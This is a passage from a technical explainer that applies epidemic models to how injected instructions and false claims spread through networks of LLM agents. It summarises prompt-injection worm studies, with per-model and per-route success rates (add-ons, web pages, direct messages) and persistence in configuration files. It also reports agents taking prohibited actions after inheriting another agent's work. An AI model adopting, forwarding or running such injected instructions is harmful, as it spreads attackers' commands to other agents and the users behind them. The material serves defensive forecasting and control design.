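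Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005), in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved half of the result without assuming independence. Below the threshold, the expected time until the infection disappears is at most (ln n + 1)/(1 − βρ/γ) average recovery periods, even if all n nodes start out infected. For 1,000 agents at half the threshold, that is under 16 recovery periods. The proof counts reinfections of nodes that are already infected, which can only overestimate the spread, so being below the threshold is enough to guarantee this bound. An infection above the threshold may still die out quickly.

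Ganesh and colleagues also gave a condition under which an infection can persist. It uses the smallest number of links leaving a group per node in the group, taken over all groups up to a given size. If β/γ times this number is above 1, the infection can last for a time that grows exponentially with that size limit. The conditions for dying out and persisting nearly coincide on complete networks and dense random ones, but on stars neither applies over a wide range of β/γ.

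The same spectral radius applies to SIR. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2008) proves that if β/γ is below 1/ρ and few nodes are infected at first, the total number ever infected stays small. It proves the converse only for certain kinds of network.

Real agents also differ in how often they write and how readily they adopt what they read. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) accounts for this by replacing each 1 in the matrix with the expected number of infections that one agent causes in another. The spectral radius of the new matrix is R. The model concerns false claims, and each entry includes the probability that the reader adopts the claim before rejecting it, so verification lowers R directly.

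### Hubs and the vanishing threshold

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, sought to explain why some computer viruses persisted for months at very low levels, although anti-virus software was usually available within weeks. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, many disappeared within two months, while the rest typically lasted 6 to 14 months. A model with an ordinary epidemic threshold could produce this pattern only if every surviving virus happened to have a spreading rate just above the threshold.

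Their explanation was that some nodes have vastly more links than others. If d is a node's number of links (its degree), a randomly chosen link leads to a node of degree d with a probability proportional to d, so an infection finds the hubs early. If ⟨d⟩ is the average degree and ⟨d²⟩ the average of its square, the SIS threshold for β/γ becomes

⟨d⟩/⟨d²⟩.

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree d falls as a power of d. When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the mean squared degree ⟨d²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and the epidemic threshold falls to zero. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* extends this result to scale-free networks where the degrees of neighbouring nodes are correlated. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, scale-free networks behave like networks whose nodes have similar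 degrees only when the exponent is above 4.

An epidemic can stay small even when the threshold is zero. For networks with an average degree of 6, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that the infected share is about 2e^(−γ/(3β)). This is 7% when β/γ is 0.1 and 0.25% when it is 0.05, which would explain the viruses that persisted at low levels.

The threshold reaches zero only in an infinite network. In a network of this kind with 1,000 agents, the largest hub has about 95 links, and the degree formula gives a threshold of about 0.1. If every agent had six links, the threshold would be 0.17. Hubs therefore make a system of this size considerably more vulnerable, but an instruction that spreads slowly enough will still die out.

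### Percolation and SIR

Newman solved SIR on networks by leaving time out. Let T be the probability that an infected agent infects a given neighbour at some point before it recovers. If the neighbour reads its content c times and each contact succeeds independently with probability p, then T = 1 − (1 − p)^c, so three contacts at 0.1 each give T = 0.27. Now mark each link in the network with probability T. The agents that marked links connect to the first infected agent are the ones the outbreak reaches. Physicists call this model bond percolation, and it has a threshold at

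T_c = ⟨d⟩/(⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩).

Unlike the SIS formula, this one subtracts ⟨d⟩ in the denominator, because an agent cannot infect the neighbour that infected it. If every agent has ten neighbours, each newly infected one has nine left to infect, and T_c is 1/9. At T = 0.1, R is 0.9 and the average outbreak has 11 agents. This is one more than the branching formula gives, because the first agent can infect all ten of its neighbours.

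In one of Newman's examples, most nodes had few links and a small number had many. The formula gave a threshold of 0.329, and simulations with 100,000 nodes gave 0.32. A well-mixed model with the same average number of transmissions put the threshold at 0.558, so it would have wrongly predicted no epidemic at T = 0.45.

The percolation formula assumes that agents are linked at random, given the number of links each one has. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes it as exact for tree-like networks, where two neighbours of an agent are rarely linked to each other. In a team whose members all write to one another, many infectious messages go to agents that already carry the instruction, so the formula tends to overestimate the spread.

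Newman also concluded that the probability of an epidemic equals the fraction of agents it infects. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that this is wrong when infectious periods vary. An agent that stays infected longer is more likely to infect each of its neighbours, so transmissions from the same agent are not independent. Newman's results for the threshold, the average outbreak size below it and the final epidemic size above it still hold.

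For example, the SIR equations at the start of this section assume a constant recovery rate, so some agents recover almost immediately. With probability R/(R + 1), an infected agent infects someone before it recovers. Otherwise it recovers first. Solving for the extinction probability gives q = 1/R. At R = 2, an outbreak starts only 50% of the time, but still reaches 80% of the population when it does.

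### A ring, a star and a complete network

The table applies the three formulas to 100 agents arranged in different ways. In the complete network, every agent has a link to every other.

| Network | Spectral radius ρ | SIS threshold 1/ρ | SIS threshold ⟨d⟩/⟨d²⟩ | SIR threshold T_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Star | 9.95 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Complete | 99 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 |

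The formulas agree on the complete network, where all agents are in the same position. On the ring, an SIR infection spreads in both directions and stops on each side at the first link that fails. At T = 0.9, the average outbreak contains 19 agents, whether the ring has 1,000 agents or a million. An SIS infection on a long ring persists only if β/γ exceeds about 1.65, over three times the spectral value, because most neighbours of an infected agent are already infected.

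Formulas that use only degrees are inaccurate for the star. They put its threshold five times lower than the spectral radius does, because they assume that links out of a hub may lead to other hubs. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated an SIS infection on a star with 10,000 outer nodes and found that it switched from dying out to surviving at the spectral value of 0.01, rather than at the degree formula's 0.0002. For SIR, a star has no real threshold. The centre can catch the infection only once, so the spread ends within two hops, and the reach rises smoothly with T.

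Spread on a star also depends on where the infection begins. Suppose β/γ is 0.2, twice the spectral threshold for 100 agents. Five times out of six, a single infected outer agent recovers before it infects the centre, and the outbreak ends. If the centre is infected first, it can infect many outer agents, and any of these can reinfect it later. Ganesh and colleagues proved that this difference becomes extreme in large stars. In a system with an orchestrator and many workers, an instruction that starts with one worker is therefore much less likely to spread than one that starts with the orchestrator.

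All these comparisons assume that each link carries its own traffic, so an agent with more links sends more messages. Niu and colleagues also considered agents that send a fixed number of messages and divide them among their neighbours. If all agents are equally susceptible, R is the same on every network, including the three in the table. Similarly, Newman had found that if T is inversely proportional to the sender's degree, no large outbreak is possible on any of his networks, because an infected agent infects at most one other on average.

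In their experiments with a real model, Niu and colleagues had six instances of xAI's Grok 4.3 answer questions, with a message sent over every link. They gave one instance a false answer to pass on, and the others accepted it if its stated reliability was higher than that of their own source. The first agent misled an average of 0.67 others on a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours and 1.67 on the complete network. On average, one in three neighbours accepted the answer in each case, so the increase came entirely from the extra links.

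For R = 1.67, the final-size equation predicts a reach of 68%. But in the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end on the complete network, the false answer reached only a third of the other agents. Each agent decided only once, when it first saw the answer, and on the complete network all five other agents saw it at the same time. This left no agents to infect on a second hop, even though R was well above 1.

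### Superspreading

R is an average, so very different patterns of spread can have the same R. It is 2 if every infected agent infects two others, and also if one in fifty infects a hundred and the rest infect nobody. In the second case, the instruction will almost certainly not spread beyond the first agent.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, describe such variation with a negative binomial distribution. Each infected individual has its own expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R, and the actual number is Poisson around that value. The dispersion parameter k sets how uneven the spread is. The variance is R + R²/k, so a small k means large differences, and a very large k leads back to the Poisson distribution. The probability that an infected individual infects nobody is (1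 + R/k)^(−k), and the extinction probability solves

q = (1 + (R/k)(1 − q))^(−k).

When k is small, it roughly equals the share of infected individuals who cause 80% of new infections, according to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*. The same paper gives values of about 0.1 for the original Covid-19 virus, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS. The equation yields the following chances that a single infected agent starts a large outbreak:

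| Dispersion k | Share infecting nobody at R = 2 | Chance of outbreak at R = 1.2 | Chance of outbreak at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (Poisson) | 14% | 31% | 80% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.16 | 66% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 3% | 11% |

The row for k = 1 matches the SIR example with varying infectious periods, which produces exactly this distribution.

When some agents spread the instruction much more than others, outbreaks become rarer but not smaller. In a well-mixed population where everyone is equally susceptible, an outbreak at R = 2 reaches 80% of agents for any value of the dispersion parameter k, because differences between individuals average out once thousands are infected. This changes if the agents that write the most also read the most. These hubs raise R itself because they catch the instruction early and also spread it.

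*Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* adds that variation allows large outbreaks even when R is below 1. At R = 0.9, the expected outbreak size is ten agents for any k, but the standard deviation rises from 30 in the Poisson case to 95 at k = 0.1. An agent that usually writes to one colleague but occasionally posts to a page that everyone reads could produce this pattern. A forecaster would have to estimate k from observed chains of infection.

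### Small populations, speed and single seeds

Simulations by Niu and colleagues show that the threshold is blurred in a small population. They simulated the spread of false claims among 32 agents, running each setting 500 times and counting an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at R = 0.64 and in 19.6% at R = 1.20. When they held R at 1.2 by giving every sender the same message budget, the outbreak rate still varied between 16% and 28% depending on the number of links per agent.

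These percentages also depend on the cut-off of seven agents. *Effects of epidemic threshold definition on disease spread statistics* (2008) includes such a minimum size in its definition of an epidemic. A forecast for a few dozen agents also has to set one, because "a large outbreak" has no natural meaning in a group that small.

R also has no unit of time, so it does not by itself determine how fast an instruction spreads. In the SIR equations, the number of infected agents at first doubles every ln 2/(R − 1) infectious periods, which is 0.69 periods at R = 2 and 3.5 at R = 1.2. An instruction with R = 1.2 that stays active for two hours per agent therefore doubles in about seven hours, while one with R = 2 that stays active in each agent's memory for 30 days doubles in about three weeks. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) reports that, exactly at the threshold, a typical SIR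 outbreak ends almost at once, while the longest last for a time proportional to the cube root of the population.

When spread is as uneven as in the last row of the superspreading table, an operator could watch several introductions die out and wrongly conclude that the system is below the threshold, even though R = 2. But if the same instruction enters through ten separate agents, the chance that at least one starts an outbreak is 69%.

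## Translating an agent system into an epidemic model

The formulas for R need contact rates, transmission probabilities and recovery rates as inputs. An agent system consists of prompts, messages, folders and logs, so a forecaster first has to decide what counts as an infected individual, a contact, a unit of time and a recovery. These decisions can change R considerably, and in one case below they determine whether a system is above or below the threshold.

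### What counts as infected

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) treat each session of an agent as a separate individual. They study unsafe strategies that one agent finds by accident and others continue, but their model also fits injected instructions. The strategy or instruction spreads as text in a session's context and leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so one language model can run an infected session and a clean one at the same time.

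If agents keep notes between sessions, it makes more sense to treat the agent and its files as one individual. In one experiment, *Mind Viruses* wiped each agent's context after every session, so it judged infection from the agent's files. An agent counted as infected if its files reflected the content and contained directions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session.

The second half of that test matters because R counts only agents that can pass the instruction on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants whose users exchange files. It separates "goal infection", where an assistant's memory holds the attacker's goal, from "full infection", where the memory also holds enough of the instruction to spread it. When the assistants ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% had the goal but only 71% were fully infected.

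The opposite error is to leave out agents that spread an instruction without obeying the rest of it. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested self-copying instructions on agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Some agents refused to run the harmful command in the instruction but still forwarded the text. The study's headline success rate counts only trials in which an agent saved the instruction, ran the command and forwarded the text. With the model Kimi-K2.5, that rate was 40%, but the agent forwarded the text in 55% of trials. With five contacts per cycle of interaction, the forwarding rate gives 2.75 new infections per cycle, compared with 2 from the headline rate.

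### Contacts by message and by retrieval

Wu and colleagues distinguish actual contacts from paths along which text could travel, such as a network that two sessions share without using it.

When agents send messages (push), the sender sets the contact rate. An agent that sends three messages an hour, each to one colleague, makes three contacts an hour if the colleagues' agents read them. When agents retrieve items (pull), the reader decides when to search, and the contact rate is the number of searches per hour multiplied by the chance that the results include an infected item.

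The chance that a clean assistant reads an infected item rises during an outbreak as infected items accumulate. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, clean assistants read an infected file 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the LLM, and then took up the injected goal 69% to 100% of the time. Only the second figure can be a constant in an epidemic model, because the first depends on how far the instruction has already spread, which the model is supposed to calculate.

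The order of contacts also affects the spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* represents its workflows as a network of assistants and file versions, with a date for every read and write. In the earlier office example, the instruction reaches the calendar agent only if the report agent reads the price agent's message before it writes the report. A map that shows only who reads whom includes this route even if the report was written first, so it can overestimate the spread.

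### The time unit and the end of an infection

Some studies measure time in hours and others in rounds of conversation. *AgentWorm* uses cycles in which each agent interacts with five others. At a success rate of 84%, the highest among its five models, an infected agent infects 4.2 others per cycle. *AgentWorm* calls this number R₀, the usual symbol for R in a population with no prior infection.

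R as defined here covers the whole infectious period. *AgentWorm* assumes that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average and R is 84. An R that high would require five new partners in every cycle, because an agent that keeps the same five partners cannot infect more than five. The study also converts its figures to continuous rates, whose ratio is 32. All of these values are far above 1, so the choice among them hardly matters here.

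Whether clean-up includes newly infected agents matters near the threshold. In another of the study's scenarios, each agent has one contact per cycle, the success rate is 63%, and operators clean half of the infected agents at the end of each cycle. If the clean-up misses agents infected during that cycle, each new case spreads the instruction for two cycles on average, and R is 1.26. If the clean-up includes them, half of the new cases never spread the instruction, so the average falls to one cycle and R is 0.63. The continuous version in *AgentWorm* matches the second assumption and predicts that the instruction dies out.

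The forecaster also has to decide what ends an infection. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) ran two models on a network of agents exposed to an extremist narrative. In one, infection was permanent. In the other, an infected agent infected each susceptible neighbour with probability 0.45 per step and recovered with probability 0.1. Both rates were defaults rather than measured values. At these rates, an infected agent has about an 89% chance of infecting a given susceptible neighbour before it recovers, so allowing recovery makes little difference.

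An infected agent often doesn't recover when it restarts. In *AgentWorm*, the instruction was still in the agent's configuration file after five restarts in all 90 trials, so only an operator's clean-up could end the infection. The study therefore uses an SIS model with clean-up as the recovery. Wu and colleagues count clean-up, quarantine and self-correction by the agent as recovery, and none of these gives lasting immunity. An agent that keeps nothing between sessions recovers when its session ends, but reading the instruction again can reinfect it.

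### From contacts to infections

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* divides agents into classes and breaks down the number of class-j agents that one infected class-i agent infects:

B_ij = λ_ij · τ_i · d_ij · s_ij · p_ij.

Here λ is the contact rate and τ is the time the infected agent stays active. The content is delivered with probability d, the reader adopts the instruction with probability s, and the reader retains it with probability p. If λ counts everything an infected agent writes, the formula also needs the retransmission probability, which is the share of the agent's output that contains the instruction. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that many losses occurred at retransmission, because infected assistants often wrote files without the instruction. If λ counts only infected output, adding this factor would count the loss twice.

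Suppose an infected agent's output reaches other agents eight times before someone cleans the agent. The instruction is in 70% of that output, 90% of those copies get past filters, half of the agents that read a copy adopt the instruction, and 60% of those keep it long enough to write it again. The transmission probability is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.19, and R is 8 × 0.19 = 1.5. Halving any one factor lowers R to 0.76.

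A forecaster has to measure each probability among the cases that passed the previous step. If half of the agents adopt and keep every instruction and the other half adopt none, adoption is 50% and retention among adopters is 100%. A forecaster who measured retention across all agents would get 50%, multiply it by the adoption rate and get 25%, half the true value.

The breakdown also shows which parameter each control lowers. Isolating message channels lowers λ, quarantining suspicious content lowers d, making startup files read-only lowers p, and detecting infected agents sooner lowers τ.

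### Mixed models and shared files

When agents run on different models, a single R hides who infects whom. Wu and colleagues use a next-generation matrix, a standard tool in epidemiology. For agents of type a that infect agents of type b, the entry is

K_ba = (λ_ab/γ_a) · q_ab,

where λ_ab is the rate at which an infected agent of type a passes content to type b, γ_a is its recovery rate, and q_ab is the chance that the reader adopts the content and continues it. R is again the spectral radius of the matrix. Wu and colleagues average q over how much of the text arrives and whether it contains a complete action, because a fragment may persuade fewer readers than the whole.

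*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with invented numbers. Networked agents can write to shared memory and send messages, while more isolated agents read some of what they produce. The entries are the average numbers of new infections from one infected agent:

| Infected agent | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
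| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But networked and isolated agents also infect each other. Starting from one infected networked agent, the expected number of new infections is 1.15 in the first generation, 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third. The growth factor per generation approaches the spectral radius, 1.09.

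If a and d are the entries within the two classes and b and c are the entries between them, with a and d both below 1, R exceeds 1 exactly when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

In the example, 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. The paper models stronger isolation and faster clean-up by lowering the entries to 0.35 and 0.08 for networked agents and to 0.10 and 0.12 for isolated ones, which reduces R to 0.38. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the expected size of an outbreak below the threshold, counting all generations. It sums the entries of (I − K)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix and v describes the first infected agents. With the lower entries, an outbreak infects 1.7 agents on average, including the first, if it starts with a networked agent, and 1.3 if it starts with an isolated one.

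The same matrix can include files as a separate type. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) does something similar for AI-generated training data. It uses separate SIR models for data collections and for the AI models trained on them, with contamination passing between the two.

Suppose that, on average, an infected agent infects 0.6 others by message and leaves behind 0.5 infected files, and each infected file infects 1.2 readers while it remains available. Files do not infect other files directly, so d is 0 and the condition becomes 0.5 × 1.2 > 1 − 0.6. This holds because 0.6 > 0.4, so the instruction can spread even though R would be 0.6 with messages alone.

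If operators clean agents twice as fast, the 0.6 and the 0.5 both halve. The product is then 0.3, well below the required 0.7, and the instruction dies out. But if the files stay in use longer and each infects 3.6 readers, the product is 0.9 and the system is above the threshold again. Cleaning an agent does not clean the files it has written. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in that run traced back to it.

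Wu and colleagues keep the chance that an outbreak begins separate from R, which describes only what happens after the first case. If agents make 50,000 independent decisions and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unsafe strategy, the chance of a first case is 39%. For injected instructions, the forecaster would count the outside pages, emails and files that agents read instead of decisions.

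Wu and colleagues also warn against estimating R from a test of a single exposure. Their experiments measured whether an agent carried out a harmful action after receiving another's unfinished work, but not whether it passed the strategy on. Jenkins's *Critical Mass*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, defines an R₀ for corrupted behaviour that spreads through networks of trust and derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes a system-wide failure. Links in such a network depend on whose output an agent acts on, so a forecaster who uses one has to avoid counting adoption again in the transmission probability.

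### Verification as a parameter

The false-claim model of Niu and colleagues from the previous section includes verification. It uses each agent's messages to assign the agent to one of four states. A susceptible agent has neither the claim nor a correction of it. An exposed agent has received the claim but not repeated it. An infectious agent uses the claim or passes it on as true. A corrected agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it. For an injected instruction, an exposed agent might be an email assistant that has stored the infected message but not yet retrieved it.

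Let s, e, x and c be the probabilities that agent i is in each of these states. With the subscript i left out, the equations are

ds/dt = −λs − vs + ωc

de/dt = λs − (σ + κ)e

dx/dt = σe − γx

dc/dt = κe + γx + vs − ωc.

λ is the rate at which infectious agents expose agent i to the claim. It is the sum of w_ij·x_j over all senders j, where w_ij is the rate at which j exposes i while j is infectious. An exposed agent adopts the claim at rate σ or rejects it at rate κ. An infectious agent corrects itself at rate γ, and a corrected agent loses its correction at rate ω. A susceptible agent may check the facts in advance, at rate v.

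The condition for spread follows from the early phase, when almost nobody is infectious. Advance checks and lost corrections then balance, so vs = ωc, and a share ω/(v + ω) of agents is susceptible. An exposed agent adopts the claim before rejecting it with probability σ/(σ + κ). An infectious agent j remains infectious for 1/γ_j on average, so it exposes agent i to the claim w_ij/γ_j times. Multiplying these gives the entries of the next-generation matrix:

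K_ij = ω_i/(v_i + ω_i) · σ_i/(σ_i + κ_i) · w_ij/γ_j.

Niu and colleagues proved that, in these equations, a small number of infections dies out if the spectral radius of K is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In a real network, the claim can still die out by chance even above the threshold.

Forwarding without verification is the special case where v and κ are zero, so every agent is susceptible and every exposed agent adopts the claim. If γ is also zero, infectious agents never stop forwarding it, which is the assumption behind the push and pull formulas for gossip. But real sessions end. If resets return infectious agents to the susceptible state at rate δ, the average infectious period is 1/(γ + δ), so R can stay finite even without verification.

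Suppose an infected agent exposes two others an hour, sessions last two hours on average, and agents adopt or reject the instruction almost immediately. Without verification, R is 4. The table shows how different checks change it:

| Verification | Susceptible share | Adoption after exposure | Infectious period | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2 hours | 4 |
| Readers reject 60% of exposures | 100% | 40% | 2 hours | 1.6 |
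| Half of the agents have a correction in advance | 50% | 100% | 2 hours | 2 |
| Infected agents correct themselves at 0.5 per hour | 100% | 100% | 1 hour | 2 |
| Rejection and self-correction | 100% | 40% | 1 hour | 0.8 |
| All three | 50% | 40% | 1 hour | 0.4 |

If readers reject a share V of exposures, R is (1 − V) times its value without verification. A system whose R would be 4 without verification falls below the threshold of 1 once V exceeds 75%. Assuming no verification means setting V to 0, and experiments can test how far a given model departs from that assumption.

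A check before an agent adopts the instruction prevents that agent from spreading it, while a check after adoption only shortens the time the agent has to spread it. The value of the later check therefore depends on how quickly the agent writes to others. The equations assume that agents send messages at a steady rate. If an agent instead sends all its messages within a minute of adopting the instruction, hourly checks will come too late for nearly all of them, and the table overstates the effect of those checks.

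An agent can also lose a correction. If it keeps the correction only in its context, a reset removes the correction along with any infection, so ω is at least as high as the reset rate. In the example, advance checks have to occur at 0.5 per hour just to keep half of the agents protected.

### Links and message budgets

Whether extra links raise R depends on how they change the number of messages. Let q be the chance that an exposure infects an agent, which combines the first two factors of K. If each link carries τ exposures during an infection, regardless of how many links there are, R is qτ times the network's spectral radius, or qτk when every agent has k links. In one of the examples by Niu and colleagues, q is 1/3 and τ is 0.12, so R reaches 1 at 25 links per agent. A group chat fits the assumption that τ stays fixed as links are added, because each additional member reads every post.

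Now suppose that each infected agent has a budget of b exposures and divides them among its recipients. This is the case from the previous section in which R is the same on every network of equally susceptible agents. Niu and colleagues proved that R equals qb if every agent has at least one recipient. The entries for each sender add up to qb, so each infected agent infects qb others on average, wherever it is in the network, and each generation is qb times the size of the last. With b = 1.8 and q = 1/3, R is 0.6 whether agents have eight links or thirty. An agent that delegates each subtask to one other agent is closer to this case.

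Gossip with a fixed fan-out limits how many peers each node contacts per round. In *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) found the threshold for SIS infections under this kind of limit. If each infected node contacts one random neighbour per step, the infection can persist on any network when its transmission probability exceeds its recovery probability. If infected nodes contact all their neighbours, the threshold depends on the network's spectral radius.

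Their model also covers the cases in between, where a node makes several random calls per step and may pick the same neighbour more than once. On average, five calls reach 1.9 different neighbours if the node has two, 4.1 if it has ten and 4.9 if it has a hundred. If repeated calls to the same neighbour in one step add nothing, more links raise R somewhat even with a fixed fan-out, but never above its value for five separate contacts. Niu and colleagues' theorem leaves out the loss from repeated calls because it counts every exposure in full.

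The theorem also fails when agents differ in susceptibility. Suppose 100 agents form a star with an orchestrator at the centre. Each infected agent makes three exposures, the orchestrator adopts 90% of what its workers send, and each worker adopts 10% of what the orchestrator sends. R is then 3 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.9. If each agent instead divided its messages equally among all the others, R would be only 0.32, because few messages would reach the orchestrator.

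The argument also works for pull if each agent reads a fixed number of items. R is then the same on every network of equally susceptible agents with equal infectious periods, but a few agents can cause most of the infections. An instruction on a page that every agent reads infects many agents at once, while one in a private file infects hardly any. A random infected agent is then much less likely to start an outbreak, as with the superspreading distributions in the previous section.

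### Random pairwise chat

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) models a population of N agents that pair up at random in each round. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers. The questioner retrieves an image from its memory and sends it with the question. If the image is malicious, the answerer stores it and may send it to another agent in a later round.

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a questioner carrying it infects a clean answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. A random pair has a carrier as questioner and a clean agent as answerer with probability c(1 − c). Since there are only half as many pairs as agents, the share in the next round is

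c(t + 1) = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2.

Gu and colleagues replace the rounds with continuous time, which gives

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The image spreads if β > 2γ and dies out otherwise. The factor of 2 appears because a carrier can infect another agent only when it asks the question, which it does in half of the rounds. This is an SIS model with R = β/(2γ), and above the threshold the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. At β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, R is 2 and half of the agents carry the image in the long run. Raising γ to 0.25 lowers R to 0.8, so the image dies out.

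Gu and colleagues call a carrier "infected" only when it also behaves harmfully. If a share c of the agents are carriers, and each behaves harmfully with probability α in a given round, the infected share is αc. In the equations, a carrier can pass the image on whether or not it behaves harmfully, so α doesn't affect the spread and R depends on all carriers.

Starting from one carrier, the time to reach a share c is

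T = 2/(β − 2γ) · [ln N + ln(c(β − 2γ)/(β − 2γ − cβ))].

With 1,000 agents, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the image reaches 40% of agents in about 76 rounds. This time grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, so a much larger population adds little. At β = 1 and γ = 0, Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. The version with separate rounds gives 17 more, because the number of carriers can grow by at most half in each round, while in continuous time new carriers begin to infect others at once.

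The recovery rate depends on the size of an agent's memory. Each agent stores up to L images and deletes the oldest when a new one arrives. It receives an image only when it answers a question, so it keeps a malicious image for about 2L rounds and asks a question in about L of them. R is therefore roughly βL. At β = 0.2, R is 0.6 when L is three and 2 when L is ten, so increasing memory alone can move the system across the threshold.

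## Measuring how often one agent infects another

The formulas for R take the transmission probability as an input. Researchers estimate it by exposing clean agents to an infected agent's content and counting how many become infected. Published rates range from zero to almost 100%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers define exposure and infection differently.

### A single trial

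To measure how often a message from the price agent infects the report agent with the "marmalade" request, an operator starts the report agent from a saved copy with its usual files and an empty context. Traces of an earlier trial could infect the agent or make it more likely to reject the request. An infected price agent then sends it one message, and the operator checks for infection using a criterion chosen in advance, such as whether the report agent's memory contains both the request and the direction to pass it on. Next, the report agent does a routine job for a clean calendar agent, and the operator checks whether the calendar agent becomes infected. Without this step, the trial measures only adoption. The operator then resets all three agents and repeats the trial.

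The exposure, including its wording, has to be the same in every trial. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) sent false claims to agents by different routes. When the final message had the same wording on every route, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect of the route (at least 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero). When agents along the way could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed one, but no effect appeared in more than two models. A trial that allows rewriting therefore measures the combined effect of the route and the rewriting, and its result may not hold for another model.

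The operator also needs trials without exposure, to check whether agents misbehave on their own. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks that each offered a chance to take a prohibited action, and recorded their actions in a log the agents could not alter. On normal tasks, four models took the prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time. When they inherited another agent's unfinished work, with the prohibited action as the next step, the rate was 40% to 95%, so the exposure accounted for almost all of the prohibited actions.

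An agent that takes no prohibited action has not necessarily refused. When Wu and colleagues cut off the inherited work partway through, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took no prohibited action in any of 60 runs, but it ran out of time in 22 and left the task unresolved in the other 38. Counting these runs as refusals would greatly exaggerate how much the model verifies.

Even 50 trials leave a wide margin of error. If 20 of 50 receivers become infected, the 95% confidence interval for the transmission probability runs from about 28% to 54%. For an agent that makes two contacts while infected, this gives an R between 0.55 and 1.08, so the operator can't tell whether the system is above the threshold. Even with zero infections in 20 trials, the true rate could be as high as almost 14%, by a calculation that Wu and colleagues apply to their normal tasks.

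### AgentWorm: five models and three routes

*AgentWorm* ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful commands. An infected agent could spread the instruction by linking to a web page that held it, recommending an add-on from a public marketplace, or sending the full text in a direct message. The researchers reset the whole environment before each trial, planted the instruction in the first agent and did not intervene after that. The infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

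The researchers tested for the three parts of success in different ways. They read the receiver's configuration file to see whether it had saved the instruction, looked for files that the command left on the computer after a restart to see whether it had run, and checked whether the agent's next reply to a routine message forwarded the instruction. The table gives each result as a share of all trials, and the last column shows overall success after the first attempt.

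| Model | Saved | Ran the command | Forwarded | All three | All three, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

Assuming agents forwarded only what they had saved, those that saved the instruction forwarded it 85% of the time with Kimi-K2.5 and about 97% of the time or more with the other models. So agents that rejected the instruction usually did so before saving it.

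The route mattered as much as the model. Across all models, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the add-on, 55% with the direct message and 51% with the web page. For GLM-5, the rate was 90% with the add-on but only 39% with the other two routes, so its average of 56% is a poor estimate for any single route. For GLM-5 agents that cannot install add-ons, 39% is the better estimate. Success also depended on the framework. An adapted add-on succeeded against Minimax-M2.5 57% of the time on Hermes Agent, a rival framework that scans add-ons and loads them only when needed, compared with 91% on OpenClaw.

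*AgentWorm* concludes that success does not depend on which harmful command is used, because the average success rates for the three commands differed only moderately, from 57% to 69%. This doesn't hold for every model. When GLM-5 received the text directly, the success rate was 62% for a command that collected details about the computer and 16% for one that fetched further orders from the attacker's server.

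Repeated attempts raised the success rate by 8 to 24 percentage points. If each attempt had the same independent chance as the first, three attempts would have taken GLM-5 from 48% to 86%, but it reached only 56%. Part of the shortfall is because infected agents retried only if the receiver had not saved the instruction. The rest suggests that a receiver that refuses once is likely to refuse again, contrary to the assumption behind the push formula for calls that sometimes fail. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained much more, from 54% to 78%. *AgentWorm* attributes most of that model's failures to errors in parsing output, which need not recur on the next attempt.

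### A coding team of six

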